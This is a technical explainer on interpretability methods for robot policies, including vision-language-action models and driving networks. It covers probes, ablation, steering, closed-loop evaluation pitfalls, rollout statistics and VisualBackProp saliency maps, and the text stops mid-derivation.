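# Interpreting continuous-control and vision-language-action robot policies

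## What robot policies are and how they are studied

A robot policy is a neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. Policies steer cars, keep four-legged robots upright on loose ground and move robot arms around a kitchen. Training, rather than an engineer, sets the values of a policy's thousands to billions of parameters, and any reasons for a given movement lie in those values. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) contrasts this with traditional robotics, where an engineer can inspect the models of geometry and control directly; when a learned policy fails, the engineer has little to examine except its behaviour. Interpretability researchers record the values the network computes as it runs, work out what information they carry, and change them to find out which ones cause the robot to move as it does.

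### The loop

Two equations describe a robot at work:

$$(a_t,\ h_t) = \pi(o_t,\ h_{t-1})$$

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t,\ a_t)$$

At time step $t$, the policy $\pi$ takes an observation $o_t$ and the memory $h_{t-1}$ from the previous step, and returns an action $a_t$ and an updated memory $h_t$. The function $f$ represents how the robot's body and the world together change the current state $s_t$ into the next one. The state includes details such as the friction of the floor, the weight of the load and a cyclist behind a parked van. The observation is only the part of the state that the sensors detect.

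Policies without memory omit $h$. Many policies produce an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, in one call, and the robot carries out some or all of it before the policy processes another image. Researchers can inspect and edit $\pi$, but they can't edit the world $f$ in the same way. When an edit to $\pi$ changes the robot's actions, those actions change its later observations through $f$, so the edit's effect on stored inputs (open loop) can differ from its effect on a moving robot (closed loop).

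### Driving, walking and following instructions

The driving networks covered here are trained by imitation. A person drives while the car records camera frames and the steering angle. The network is then trained to output an angle close to the human's for each frame, usually by minimizing the squared difference. Because the input is an image and the output may be a single number, researchers have mostly tried to find out which parts of the image that number depends on.

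Imitation works less well for legged robots because nobody can demonstrate the right command for each of a dozen motors at every instant. Engineers therefore train walking controllers by reinforcement learning. The network issues commands in a simulator, a formula scores the result (points for keeping the requested speed, deductions for falling or wasting energy), and training raises the expected total score. In simulation, the robot can fall many times without damage. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's current tools run thousands of simulated robots in parallel. The simulator also holds exact values for friction and payload, which a robot outdoors cannot measure directly. Such quantities are called privileged information. Many walking controllers have no camera and rely on proprioception, the robot's readings of its own body, such as joint angles, joint speeds and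 tilt. These controllers can infer properties of the ground only from how the legs respond to it. Some encode that evidence in a compact internal vector called a latent.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) take camera images and a plain-language instruction and output movements for a robot, usually an arm with a gripper. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the boom in VLAs to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. RT-2 is a large language model with image input that Google trained to generate robot actions directly. VLAs also learn mainly by imitation, but they start from a network already trained on a large amount of text and images. One of the main things researchers look for inside VLAs is what remains of that earlier training once the network controls a robot.

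### From image and instruction to movement

The front half of a VLA is much the same in all the common designs. An image encoder cuts each picture into patches and turns every patch into a vector. The words of the instruction become vectors too, as do the proprioceptive readings in models that take them. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the resulting stack of vectors as $X_0$, and the network then passes it through $L$ layers:

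$$X_{\ell+1} = T_{\ell+1}(X_\ell), \qquad \ell = 0, \dots, L-1$$

The backbone of a vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a pretrained vision-language model. It is a transformer, the architecture used by today's language models. Each layer adds its output to the vectors it received, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Activations are the values inside the network at a given moment, including those in the residual stream.

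The designs differ in how they output actions. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, is built around the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2, so it outputs tokens, the units of the language model's vocabulary. Each action consists of seven numbers: a displacement along three axes, a rotation about three axes and a gripper command. The designers divided the range of each number into bins and gave each bin a token. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* that designers usually choose a small set of tokens that the original model rarely used. The network predicts one token per number, using each token as input when predicting the next, and a decoder turns the complete string back into an action. π0-FAST, from the company Physical Intelligence, also predicts one token after another, but its string encodes a compressed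 action chunk rather than a single step.

π0 and π0.5, from the same company, generate their movements without action tokens. The backbone processes the images and the instruction as before, and a second, smaller transformer, the action expert, produces a continuous chunk by flow matching, a method for turning random noise into data along a learned path. Training takes a chunk $A$ from a demonstration and a chunk $\varepsilon$ of pure noise in the same shape, and mixes them in a proportion $\tau$ between 0 and 1:

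$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon$$

The expert receives the mixture, together with the backbone's activations $X$, and training pushes its output $v_\theta$ towards the direction that leads from the noise to the demonstration:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(A^{\tau}, \tau, X) - (A - \varepsilon)\big\rVert^2$$

When the robot runs there is no demonstration to aim at. The expert starts from fresh noise at $\tau = 0$ and takes small steps of size $\delta$,

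$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, \tau, X),$$

until $\tau$ reaches 1 and the noise has turned into a smooth run of commands. In π0.5 the chunk has 50 positions. Different noise can give a different chunk from the same picture and the same instruction, so one rollout (one complete attempt at a task) proves little.

How the expert reads the backbone varies by model. In π0.5, as Grant and colleagues describe it, the expert reads the backbone's vectors at every layer. In SmolVLA, a small model with 450 million parameters, layers that read the backbone alternate with layers in which the action positions exchange information only among themselves. Both designs have two streams to study, so two papers on "π0.5" may be about different parts of it. Buurmeijer and colleagues fit their probes only to the backbone, while Grant and colleagues overwrite activations in the expert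 when they transplant one task's movement into another scene.

Most VLAs need fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller set of demonstrations, before they work well on a particular robot. Häon and colleagues used a UR5, an industrial arm, in a set-up that π0-FAST's training data did not include. The model could not do their tasks there without further training, so they fine-tuned it on 75 recordings of the arm putting a toy penguin in a basket and 120 of it putting a toy seal on a plate. Researchers therefore study a checkpoint, one saved set of weights produced by a particular course of training. For example, a π0.5 fine-tuned for a simulator and a π0.5 fine-tuned for a real arm have the same design but different weights.

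### LIBERO and DROID

Much of the evidence on VLAs comes from two test beds. One is LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 40 household tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket, grouped into four suites. Three suites centre on goals, objects and spatial arrangements, respectively, and the fourth on longer tasks with several steps. LIBERO takes few resources to run and is easy to repeat. Grant and colleagues ran more than 420,000 rollouts on LIBERO and three other benchmarks, far more than anyone could run on physical robot arms.

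Fine-tuned policies do well on LIBERO. In Grant and colleagues' baseline runs, π0.5 succeeded in 86.0% to 93.2% of rollouts, depending on the suite. But the same paper cites a robustness benchmark by Zhou and colleagues in which moving the objects slightly reduced the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 to zero on every LIBERO task, and that of π0.5 to at most 38%. An internal mechanism found on unperturbed LIBERO scenes may therefore belong to a policy that works only when objects are where they were in training.

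DROID is both a collection of demonstrations on real robots and the standard hardware that goes with it. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark modelled on this robot, lists a Franka Panda arm with seven joints, a two-finger Robotiq gripper, one camera beside the scene and one on the wrist. Because many laboratories own the same set-up, they can run each other's policies with little adjustment. Rollouts on real robots are slow, so studies use few of them. Buurmeijer and colleagues, for example, used 50 per method on each hardware task. With 50 rollouts, a measured success rate of 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so small differences between methods on hardware are weak evidence that one is better.

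### How far the studied models lag behind

Researchers need a policy's weights to study its internals, so they work with open models, though the ones they have studied most are no longer the best.

No single ranking establishes which robot model leads in late 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the model of that name on 10 November as Google DeepMind's most capable VLA. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026), the company reports success rates 30% to 100% above the earlier baseline, depending on the type of task, across more than 200 real-world tasks. Only Google's robotics partners have access. Physical Intelligence released π0.7 in April and in October opened a trial service through which customers fine-tune and run its latest models on computers that the company manages (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Such a service gives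 customers commands for a robot, but an interpretability researcher would also need the activations. NVIDIA's GR00T 2, announced in November, is open, and Docca reports an average success rate over 50 tasks of 71% after one demonstration per task and 95% after five.

Physical Intelligence's list of releases dates π0.5 to 22 April 2025, and NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.5* (2025) gives 11 June 2025 for GR00T N1.5, which Grant and colleagues also examined. Both models are roughly a year and a half older than the newest releases.

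The gap in ability is easier to see on NVIDIA's RoboLab leaderboard, which covers 120 simulated tasks with the DROID arm. π0.5 succeeds in 28.0% of its attempts, π0-FAST in 15.5% and π0 in 5.0%. The best VLA listed, BiMind v0.5, succeeds in 49.2%. The top entry overall, AMP1, which NVIDIA classes as an agentic language model, succeeds in 86.0%. NVIDIA also reports that the rankings correlate strongly with those on *RoboArena*, where evaluators at seven academic institutions compare pairs of policies on real DROID robots without knowing which is which. The RoboLab leaderboard has no entry for Gemini Robotics, π0.7 or GR00T 2, so it can't be used to measure how the π models listed compare with them. Docca, however, counts GR00T 2 among the top three on RoboLab when only VLAs and world action models are compared.

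How much this matters depends on what has changed inside the models. π0.7 keeps the layout of its predecessors, with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma3 backbone and an 860-million-parameter action expert, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. The methods that work on π0.5 should at least be applicable to it, though the findings may differ. GR00T 2 is a world action model. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* describes this type as replacing the vision-language backbone with a network that predicts how a video scene will evolve. Findings about where a vision-language backbone stores words and objects give no strong reason to expect the same in such a network.

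### The tools

Findings about a policy's internals support claims of different strength. Information may be present in an activation without the policy using it. An activation may be sufficient for a behaviour, meaning that inserting it produces the behaviour, or necessary, meaning that the behaviour fails without it. Most disputes over a finding are about which of these the experiment tested.

A linear probe tests for presence. The researcher records activations $x$ alongside a known quantity $\xi$, say the height of the gripper, and fits

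$$\hat{\xi} = W^\top x + b$$

on part of the data, then scores the prediction on the rest. For continuous quantities the usual score is $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for doing no better than the average. A high score means that the quantity can be read off the activation by a weighted sum. It leaves open whether any later layer does so. Robots add a trap of their own here, because a model that receives proprioception as an input already has the position of the arm, and the probe may only be recovering what went in. OpenVLA gets a single image and no proprioception, so a probe that recovers the arm's position from its activations is a more interesting result.

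Ablation removes something and tests for necessity. The researcher sets a layer's output to zero or to its average, or deletes one direction $d$ of unit length from the activation:

$$x \leftarrow x - (x^\top d)\,d$$

If a robot fails after part of its policy is removed, that part was necessary, but it may not hold the skill itself. Grant and colleagues found that zeroing any single layer of X-VLA, a model with a billion parameters, reduced success to 0% on all four LIBERO suites. This probably happened because the later layers received input unlike anything in training and the whole computation broke down, not because each layer separately holds the skill. Removing one layer of SmolVLA's expert lowered success on the LIBERO-Goal suite only from 74.8% to 71.0% on average. That result is also ambiguous, because other layers may carry the same information as the missing one.

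In activation injection the researcher records the activations $H^A$ of a successful rollout A, then starts a different rollout B and at every time step overwrites the chosen layers $\ell$:

$$H_t^{B,(\ell)} \leftarrow H_t^{A,(\ell)}$$

If the robot in scene B makes the movement from scene A, the transplanted activations were sufficient to produce it. How much this reveals depends on which layers are overwritten. Overwriting every layer, or the last layers before the output, is close to replaying the recorded commands, so success there is much less surprising than success from overwriting a single early layer.

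Steering also tests sufficiency, with a lighter touch. The researcher adds a chosen direction to the activation at some strength $\alpha$ while the policy runs:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha d$$

The direction may come from a probe's weights or from comparing two sets of rollouts. Häon and colleagues use a variant in which they hold a group of neurons at a fixed value. If the robot moves higher as $\alpha$ grows, the direction has a causal effect on height. But adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will change the robot's behavior, so a convincing experiment includes random directions for comparison, as Häon and colleagues' did. Even then, the policy may control height through a different mechanism without the intervention.

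Saliency maps concern the input. One common version colours each pixel $o_i$ by how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in it,

$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial a}{\partial o_i}\right|,$$

and another covers patches of the image and records how far the command moves, which amounts to an ablation of the input. Both show where in the picture the output is sensitive, for that frame and that method. What the network computes from those pixels is a separate matter.

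The other tools mostly start from a quantity or a contrast that the researcher has picked in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a list of candidates instead. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + c$$

TopK keeps the largest entries of $z$ and sets the others to zero, and training makes $\hat{x}$ resemble $x$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a feature. A person names a feature, such as "gripper closing", by looking at the rollouts in which it is strong. Buurmeijer and colleagues prefer to choose their quantities beforehand so that they can measure success against a known truth instead of interpreting the strongest examples afterward. Grant and colleagues use SAEs, but they count a feature as a mechanism only if intervening on it produces the expected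 effect in rollouts.

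## Why an intervention has to be tested with the robot moving

Once a robot moves, feedback can amplify the effect an edit had when tested on stored inputs, or cancel most of it. Feedback can also carry the robot into states that training never covered, where the network's output is unknown. A robot with a single coordinate is enough to show how wrong a prediction from stored inputs can be.

### A robot on a line

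Let $x$ be the robot's distance from its target in centimetres. At each step the position changes by the action $a$, and the policy moves the robot back towards the target:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + a_t, \qquad a_t = -k\,x_t + b$$

The gain $k$ is the fraction of the remaining distance that the policy removes in one step. The steering push $b$ is zero in the unedited policy. Suppose $k = 0.2$, $b = 1$ cm, and the robot starts at the target.

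In recordings of the unsteered robot, $x$ is always 0, so an open-loop measurement shows steering adding exactly 1 cm to every command. Adding up the pushes predicts that the robot will be 50 cm away after 50 steps. The moving robot gets to 1 cm, then 1.8, then 2.44, because the policy pulls back harder the further it has drifted. From a start at the target, the position is

$$x_t = \frac{b}{k}\left(1 - (1-k)^t\right),$$

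which comes to 4.46 cm after ten steps and settles at $b/k = 5$ cm, where push and correction cancel. The measurement was exact, but the prediction was ten times too large.

Halving $k$ doubles the offset to 10 cm. This effect can't be seen in the same recordings, because at $x = 0$ the term $kx$ is zero whatever the gain. If the correction is ablated completely, so that $k = 0$, and there is no push, a robot that starts at the target stays there even in a full rollout, as it did before the ablation. If someone then knocks it 3 cm to the side, the intact policy brings it back to within about 0.3 cm in ten steps, while the ablated one leaves it 3 cm off permanently. An ablation study without any disturbance would therefore make the correction look unnecessary, even though the robot needs it to return to the target.

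Without a push, each step multiplies the offset by $1-k$, so the gain also decides whether the loop is stable:

| Gain $k$ | Multiplier $1-k$ | A 4 cm offset over the next three steps |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.1 | 4.4, 4.8, 5.3: grows |
| 0 | 1 | 4, 4, 4: stays |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.2, 2.6, 2.0: shrinks |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −2, 1, −0.5: oscillates and dies out |
| 2 | −1 | −4, 4, −4: oscillates for ever |
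| 2.5 | −1.5 | −6, 9, −13.5: oscillates and diverges |

Real robots oscillate and diverge at lower gains because their sensor readings arrive late. If the policy acts on a position that is one step old, the robot oscillates above $k = 0.25$ and diverges above $k = 1$. An edit that strengthens a correction can therefore look like an improvement on stored frames but make the arm oscillate. With a gain of −0.1, the policy moves slightly away from the target, and the steady 1 cm push puts the robot more than 11 metres away after 50 steps.

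This assumes that the rule $a = -kx + b$ holds everywhere. At best, a trained network follows such a rule only near the states in its demonstrations. If the demonstrations covered 3 cm on either side of the target, even the closed-loop prediction of 5 cm is an extrapolation.

### Direct and total effects

The direct effect of an edit is the change in one action while the observation and the policy's memory stay the same. The total effect is the difference between the edited and the unedited trajectory. For small changes a linear approximation connects them. Let $\delta_t$ be the difference in state at step $t$, $g$ the direct effect, $A$ the influence of the current state on the next one, $B$ the influence of the action, and $K$ the policy's response to a change in state. If these stay roughly constant, then

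$$\delta_T = \sum_{j=0}^{T-1} (A + BK)^j\, B\,g$$

In the example, $A = B = 1$, $K = -k$ and $g = b$. Adding up the direct effects is correct only when $A + BK = 1$, which here means that the policy ignores the robot's position. If the policy has memory, the state must include it too, because an edit can persist in memory even if the robot has hardly moved.

Jeong, Choi and colleagues measured both effects in a VLA in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). They steered OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs chunks of eight continuous actions, towards or away from one of two mugs. Over a single chunk, changing the steering strength from −8 to 8 moved the gripper a median of 8.9 mm closer to the white mug across 20 states, while random directions of the same size moved it 0.2 mm. In a closed-loop run, they steered at six successive calls of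 the policy, 2.4 seconds in all. The gripper ended 20 cm from the mug at a strength of −16, 11.8 cm at 0 and 9 cm at 16.

If doubling the steering strength doubles the effect of one chunk, and the effects add up over six chunks, the gripper's end positions at the two extremes should be 10.7 cm apart. They were 11 cm apart, but steering away from the mug moved the gripper 8.2 cm and steering towards it only 2.8 cm, probably because the unsteered arm was already moving towards it. For the other mug, the same calculation gives a distance of 11.2 cm, but the measured distance was 5.7 cm. These trajectories come from one episode, so they can't establish a general ratio between direct and total effects, but they show that the ratio can differ by a factor of two between two objects on the same table.

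### Small errors that compound

Researchers in imitation learning met this problem long before anyone steered a VLA. Standard training assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as training inputs. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed what happens when the policy's own actions determine its later inputs. Suppose that, on the states an expert visits, the policy picks a different action from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the total cost $J$ over $T$ steps satisfies

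$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert. One factor of $T$ counts the chances to make a first mistake, and the other counts the steps that the mistake can spoil. Take a policy that errs once in a thousand steps and never recovers. Over 100 steps it spends about 4.9 of them in error on average, where a count based on the expert's states would give 0.1. Over 200 steps the figure is 18.8, nearly four times as high.

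Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems do reach this quadratic growth. They also give a milder bound of $uT\varepsilon$ on the extra cost, where $\varepsilon$ is measured on the states that the policy itself visits and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. $u$ is small wherever the expert can recover within a few steps. Their training method, DAgger, therefore runs the current policy, has the expert give the right action for every state it reached, adds those examples to the data and trains again.

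Continuous commands can make the problem worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some simple-looking control problems, a policy's closed-loop error exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. The growing rows of the table above show how a loop can do this. The proof covers the worst case, and a robot that keeps correcting itself need not behave that way. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies: carrying out actions in chunks and collecting demonstrations that stray from the expert's usual path.

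The same reasoning applies to an edited policy if we treat the unedited one as the expert. A low rate of disagreement on the original policy's recordings limits the damage only through the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound, which may be too loose to rule out complete failure on a task of several hundred steps. For example, when Grant and colleagues replaced activations in π0.5 with sparse-autoencoder reconstructions that had an $R^2$ above 0.95, success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%.

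### Prediction error and driving quality

A driving network with low open-loop steering error does not necessarily drive well. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks in the CARLA driving simulator, measured each network's error on recorded expert driving, and then had it drive to destinations in a town not used in training. Among the half with the lowest errors, the correlation between mean squared steering error and success rate had a magnitude of 0.39. (Leaving out the worst half narrows the range of errors, which by itself tends to weaken a correlation.) When they compared networks that differed in one design choice, the network with the lowest squared error was also the best driver in 6 of 12 cases.

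Two of the networks had similar errors on the recordings, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. Codevilla and colleagues point to the timing of errors, because random noise makes a car wobble around its path, while a steady bias takes it off the road. For the robot on a line, a constant push of 1 cm and random pushes with a standard deviation of 1 cm have the same mean squared error. At $k = 0.2$, however, the constant push displaces the robot by 5 cm, and the random pushes make it wander with a standard deviation of 1.7 cm. Timing can't be the whole explanation, though, because Codevilla and colleagues also tried a metric that accumulates errors over successive steps, and it predicted success no better. Changing the recordings helped more. The correlation rose to 0.54 with noise added to the expert's steering, and to 0.77 with views from two extra cameras facing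 30 degrees left and right. Both changes add views that a car would have after drifting off course.

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) evaluated 82 variants of a newer driving model on harder CARLA routes, which averaged 1.5 km. It scored driving by distance completed, with deductions for collisions and traffic offences. The two best metrics designed in 2018, which had reached about 0.65, reached 0.22 and 0.56 on this test. A metric that gives more weight to errors where the model is uncertain reached 0.69.

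In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published driving systems instead of variants of one. Across seven of them, the distance between the planned and the recorded path had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the closed-loop score, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few systems. An open-loop score from the NAVSIM benchmark correlated much better, at 0.90 across eight systems. NAVSIM checks whether a car following the planned path would hit anything, leave the road or fail to make progress, so it contains a rough model of the world's response, although the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. One system, SafeDrive, had the best safety scores of the eight and came third on NAVSIM, but dropped to fifth in closed loop, where the score penalizes driving too slowly. Aich and colleagues found the NAVSIM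 score less useful on their own routes, so the 0.90 may not hold for other sets of models.

A driving model may not need a camera to get a good open-loop score. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier result in which a small network that received only the car's speed and acceleration matched the best open-loop scores on nuScenes, a standard set of driving recordings. Networks with cameras can rely on such shortcuts too. *LaWanle* (2026) cites tests in which UniAD and VAD, two widely used driving models, collided in 89% and 93% of simulated encounters with a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle.

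### Robot arms that never start

Manipulation policies have the same problem, and one failure doesn't show up in recordings at all. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of policy to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket, then compared their errors on 25 demonstrations not used in training with their success in 930 rollouts on a low-cost arm. With 200 training demonstrations each, the policies with lower errors tended to do worse on the robot (rank correlation +0.90 between error and success). A version of Diffusion Policy, which generates action chunks from noise, had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts.

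In 96% of its rollouts the arm never left its rest position. A human demonstrator always moves eventually, so no demonstration can contain this failure. SmolVLA and π0.5, the two policies that Cowling could compare most fairly, had nearly equal errors (4.98 and 5.11) and succeeded about equally often once the arm had started (71% and 73%). But over all rollouts SmolVLA succeeded in 38% and π0.5 in 73%, almost entirely because SmolVLA's arm often failed to start. Part of the +0.90 is an artefact, because Cowling scored some policies over longer stretches of future actions than others, and errors grow with distance into the future. This doesn't affect the comparison of SmolVLA with π0.5.

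Some offline measures predict success better than others. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) reports that, across 27 policies in simulation, the correlation between squared error and success strengthened from −0.56 to −0.74 when the error was measured only over the critical parts of each task. But *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026) found essentially no relation between the best validation loss and success at inserting an object (a correlation of +0.08). An interpretability researcher can use open-loop error to discard edits that obviously break the policy, but needs rollouts to rank the rest.

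### Designing a closed-loop test

A good test compares the edited and unedited policies from the same starting states. Suppose the original succeeds in 70 of 100 layouts and the edited policy in 60. If each policy ran on its own independently chosen layouts, the standard error of the ten-point difference would be 6.7 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Running both on the same layouts would reduce the standard error to 3.6 points if the edit turned 12 successes into failures and 2 failures into successes. Policies that generate actions from noise should also receive the same noise in both runs, as Grant and colleagues did in their physical experiments with π0.5, though not in simulation. Pairing helps less as the two trajectories diverge, because the policies then receive different images even though the noise is the same.

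The starting layouts have to vary as well. In one set of experiments by Grant and colleagues, each condition had 500 rollouts, 50 for each of ten tasks, but the software started every rollout of a task from the same state. Those 500 rollouts measure the effect of sampling noise well but cover only ten layouts.

Random directions used for comparison should have the same norm, or length, as the real one. Grant and colleagues injected activations from one task into the policy controlling a UR10e arm while it had instructions for another. The arm carried out the injected task in 26 of 26 rollouts, and in 18 of 26 when the two tasks were swapped. Random vectors of the same norm produced that behavior in 0 of 25 and 1 of 23 rollouts, so the effect doesn't come from just any disturbance of that size. This control is fairly lenient, though, because a random vector in a space of thousands of dimensions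 mostly points in directions that later layers may ignore. An edit taken from a real but wrong task is a stricter control, and Grant and colleagues used such edits in other experiments.

Researchers should test several strengths and report the success rate next to the behaviour they are trying to change. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) used the method of Häon and colleagues to raise the arm, holding selected neurons in OpenVLA at values of 5, 10 and 20. Averaged over the four LIBERO suites, success was 71.4% without steering and 70.8%, 71.3% and 27.4% at those values. At the highest value, the arm's average height was lower than without steering in all four suites. When they steered for speed instead, success fell from 71.6% to 57.9% and then to below 2%.

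Steering can appear to increase a behaviour on one measure and decrease it on another. In X-VLA, the strongest fixed steering nearly quadrupled the "area above threshold", a total of the arm's height above a set level over the whole rollout. But average height fell slightly, and the success rate dropped from 59% to 25%. The area may have grown because failed rollouts run until time is up and so have longer to accumulate it. Babu and colleagues then used feedback to adjust the steering strength while the robot moved, which kept the success rate close to normal.

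The final displacement under steady steering also depends on both the size of the push and the strength of the correction, so it can't separate the two. On the line, a push of 1 cm with $k = 0.2$ and a push of 0.5 cm with $k = 0.1$ both end at 5 cm. Applying the edit for a single step does separate them. The first displacement is $b$, which measures the direct effect, and $b(1-k)^n$ remains after $n$ further steps, so the rate of return measures the feedback. Pulses at different moments, such as during the reach, the grasp and the release, also show when in the task an activation matters.

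To test an ablation, the researcher has to introduce a disturbance that the removed part would have handled, such as a nudge to the arm, a patch of slippery floor or an object that moves after the rollout has begun. The researcher also has to run the unedited policy under the same disturbance, because many VLAs fail under small changes even when nothing has been removed.

On hardware, the order of the rollouts matters too, because daylight changes and grippers wear. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes how a team at the Toyota Research Institute runs 50 rollouts per task, policy and condition on real robots and 200 in simulation. The team runs the policies in random order within each set of starting conditions, and the evaluation is blind. Success can also be hard to judge. Cowling checked 1,340 outcome labels against camera recordings and corrected 27.

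### How many rollouts are enough

A success rate of 8 out of 10 sounds precise and isn't. For $n$ independent rollouts with observed rate $\hat p$, the 95% Wilson interval, which behaves well even near 0 and 1, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) tabulates the uncertainty in a success rate measured over ten trials. For 8 successes, the range is 49% to 94%. *RoboLab* estimates that when the true rate is near 50%, the uncertainty is about 30 percentage points either way for 10 rollouts and 10 points for 100.

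Comparing two policies takes more. To detect a difference between success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, each policy needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent rollouts. For 60% against 70% this gives 353, close to the 356 in *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field. The same formula shows that 50 rollouts per condition, a common number on hardware, can reliably detect only differences of about 28 points when success is near 50%. Many steering and injection effects are larger than that. The 95% interval for Grant and colleagues' 26 out of 26 starts at 87%, and the one for 0 out of 24 without injection ends at 14%, so some 25 rollouts per condition were plenty. Claims that an edit leaves success unchanged, or improves it by five points, need hundreds. *Physical AI* cites an audit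 of LIBERO results in which many reported improvements were not statistically significant.

These counts assume independent rollouts. Ten attempts with the same mug are weak evidence about other mugs, and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* advises basing claims about unseen objects on the number of objects rather than rollouts. Pooling tasks can also mislead. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) combines all the successes and failures on a benchmark into one Bayesian estimate, which is reasonable for an overall rate. But an edit that ruins performance on one task and improves it on another could leave that estimate unchanged, so a study of mechanisms should also report the rate for each task.

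Two recent approaches reduce the time needed on real robots. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses sequential tests, which let researchers check results as they arrive and stop early without raising the risk of a false positive. It also replaces success-or-failure outcomes with more informative scores. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a small number of real rollouts with many simulated ones in a single confidence interval. How much time this saves depends on how well the simulator predicts real outcomes. Researchers need to check this again for edited policies, because an edit can push the robot into contacts and postures that nobody has compared between simulator and robot.

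## What driving networks look at

PilotNet, a network that NVIDIA built to steer a car, takes one frame from a front-facing camera and outputs the inverse turning radius, which is zero on a straight road and grows as the turn tightens. Five convolutional layers slide small filters over the image and produce feature maps, grids whose values are high wherever a filter's pattern occurs. Three fully connected layers turn the last of these maps into the steering command. NVIDIA's engineers trained PilotNet on frames from human driving and added simulated views from a car that was off-centre or at an angle, each paired with the command that would bring it back. In road tests, the car kept its lane on roads with and without painted markings, but the engineers could not tell from the training which parts of the picture the network was using.

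### VisualBackProp

Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, proposed a way to find out that reuses numbers the network has already computed. Each convolutional layer $\ell$ produces $K_\ell$ feature maps $F_k$, with negative values set to zero. The method first averages them into one map per layer:

$$A^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{K_\ell}\sum_{k} F_k^{(\ell)}$$

The deepest map is the coarsest. The method enlarges it to the size of the map one layer below, multiplies the two position by position, and repeats this down to the first layer. For PilotNet's five layers,

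$$M^{(5)} = A^{(5)}, \qquad M^{(\ell)} = A^{(\ell)} \odot U\big(M^{(\ell+1)}\big), \quad \ell = 4, 3, 2, 1$$

where $U$ is the enlargement, a convolution run in reverse with every weight set to 1. One more enlargement brings the result to the size of the camera image, and rescaling to the range 0 to 1 gives the final mask. A spot stays bright only if the network is active there at every level, so the deep layers select the regions and the shallow ones sharpen their outlines. A mask took 2.0 milliseconds on a laptop graphics card, against 24.6 for layer-wise relevance propagation, an established method that gave similar pictures. That made it fast enough to run in the car.

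In a follow-up paper, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) applied the method to PilotNet. The masks highlighted lane markings and the lower edges of other cars, but not a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. On a street without markings they highlighted parked cars, and elsewhere they highlighted the grass at the roadside. They also highlighted a half-hidden construction vehicle of a type that, as far as the engineers knew, was not in the training data.

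These are selected pictures, so the paper adds a test. The engineers took all pixels above a brightness threshold in the mask, enlarged those regions by 30 pixels, and shifted them sideways while the background stayed in place. They then shifted only the background, and then the whole image. Over 200 images, the median steering command changed linearly with the shift of the salient regions, by nearly as much as when the whole image shifted. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect.

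This is better evidence than the masks themselves, because the shifted image passes through the entire network. VisualBackProp doesn't. The 2016 paper defines the contribution $\varphi$ of a pixel $X$ to the last convolutional layer as a sum over all paths $P$ from the pixel through the network, and proves that the mask computes a simpler sum:

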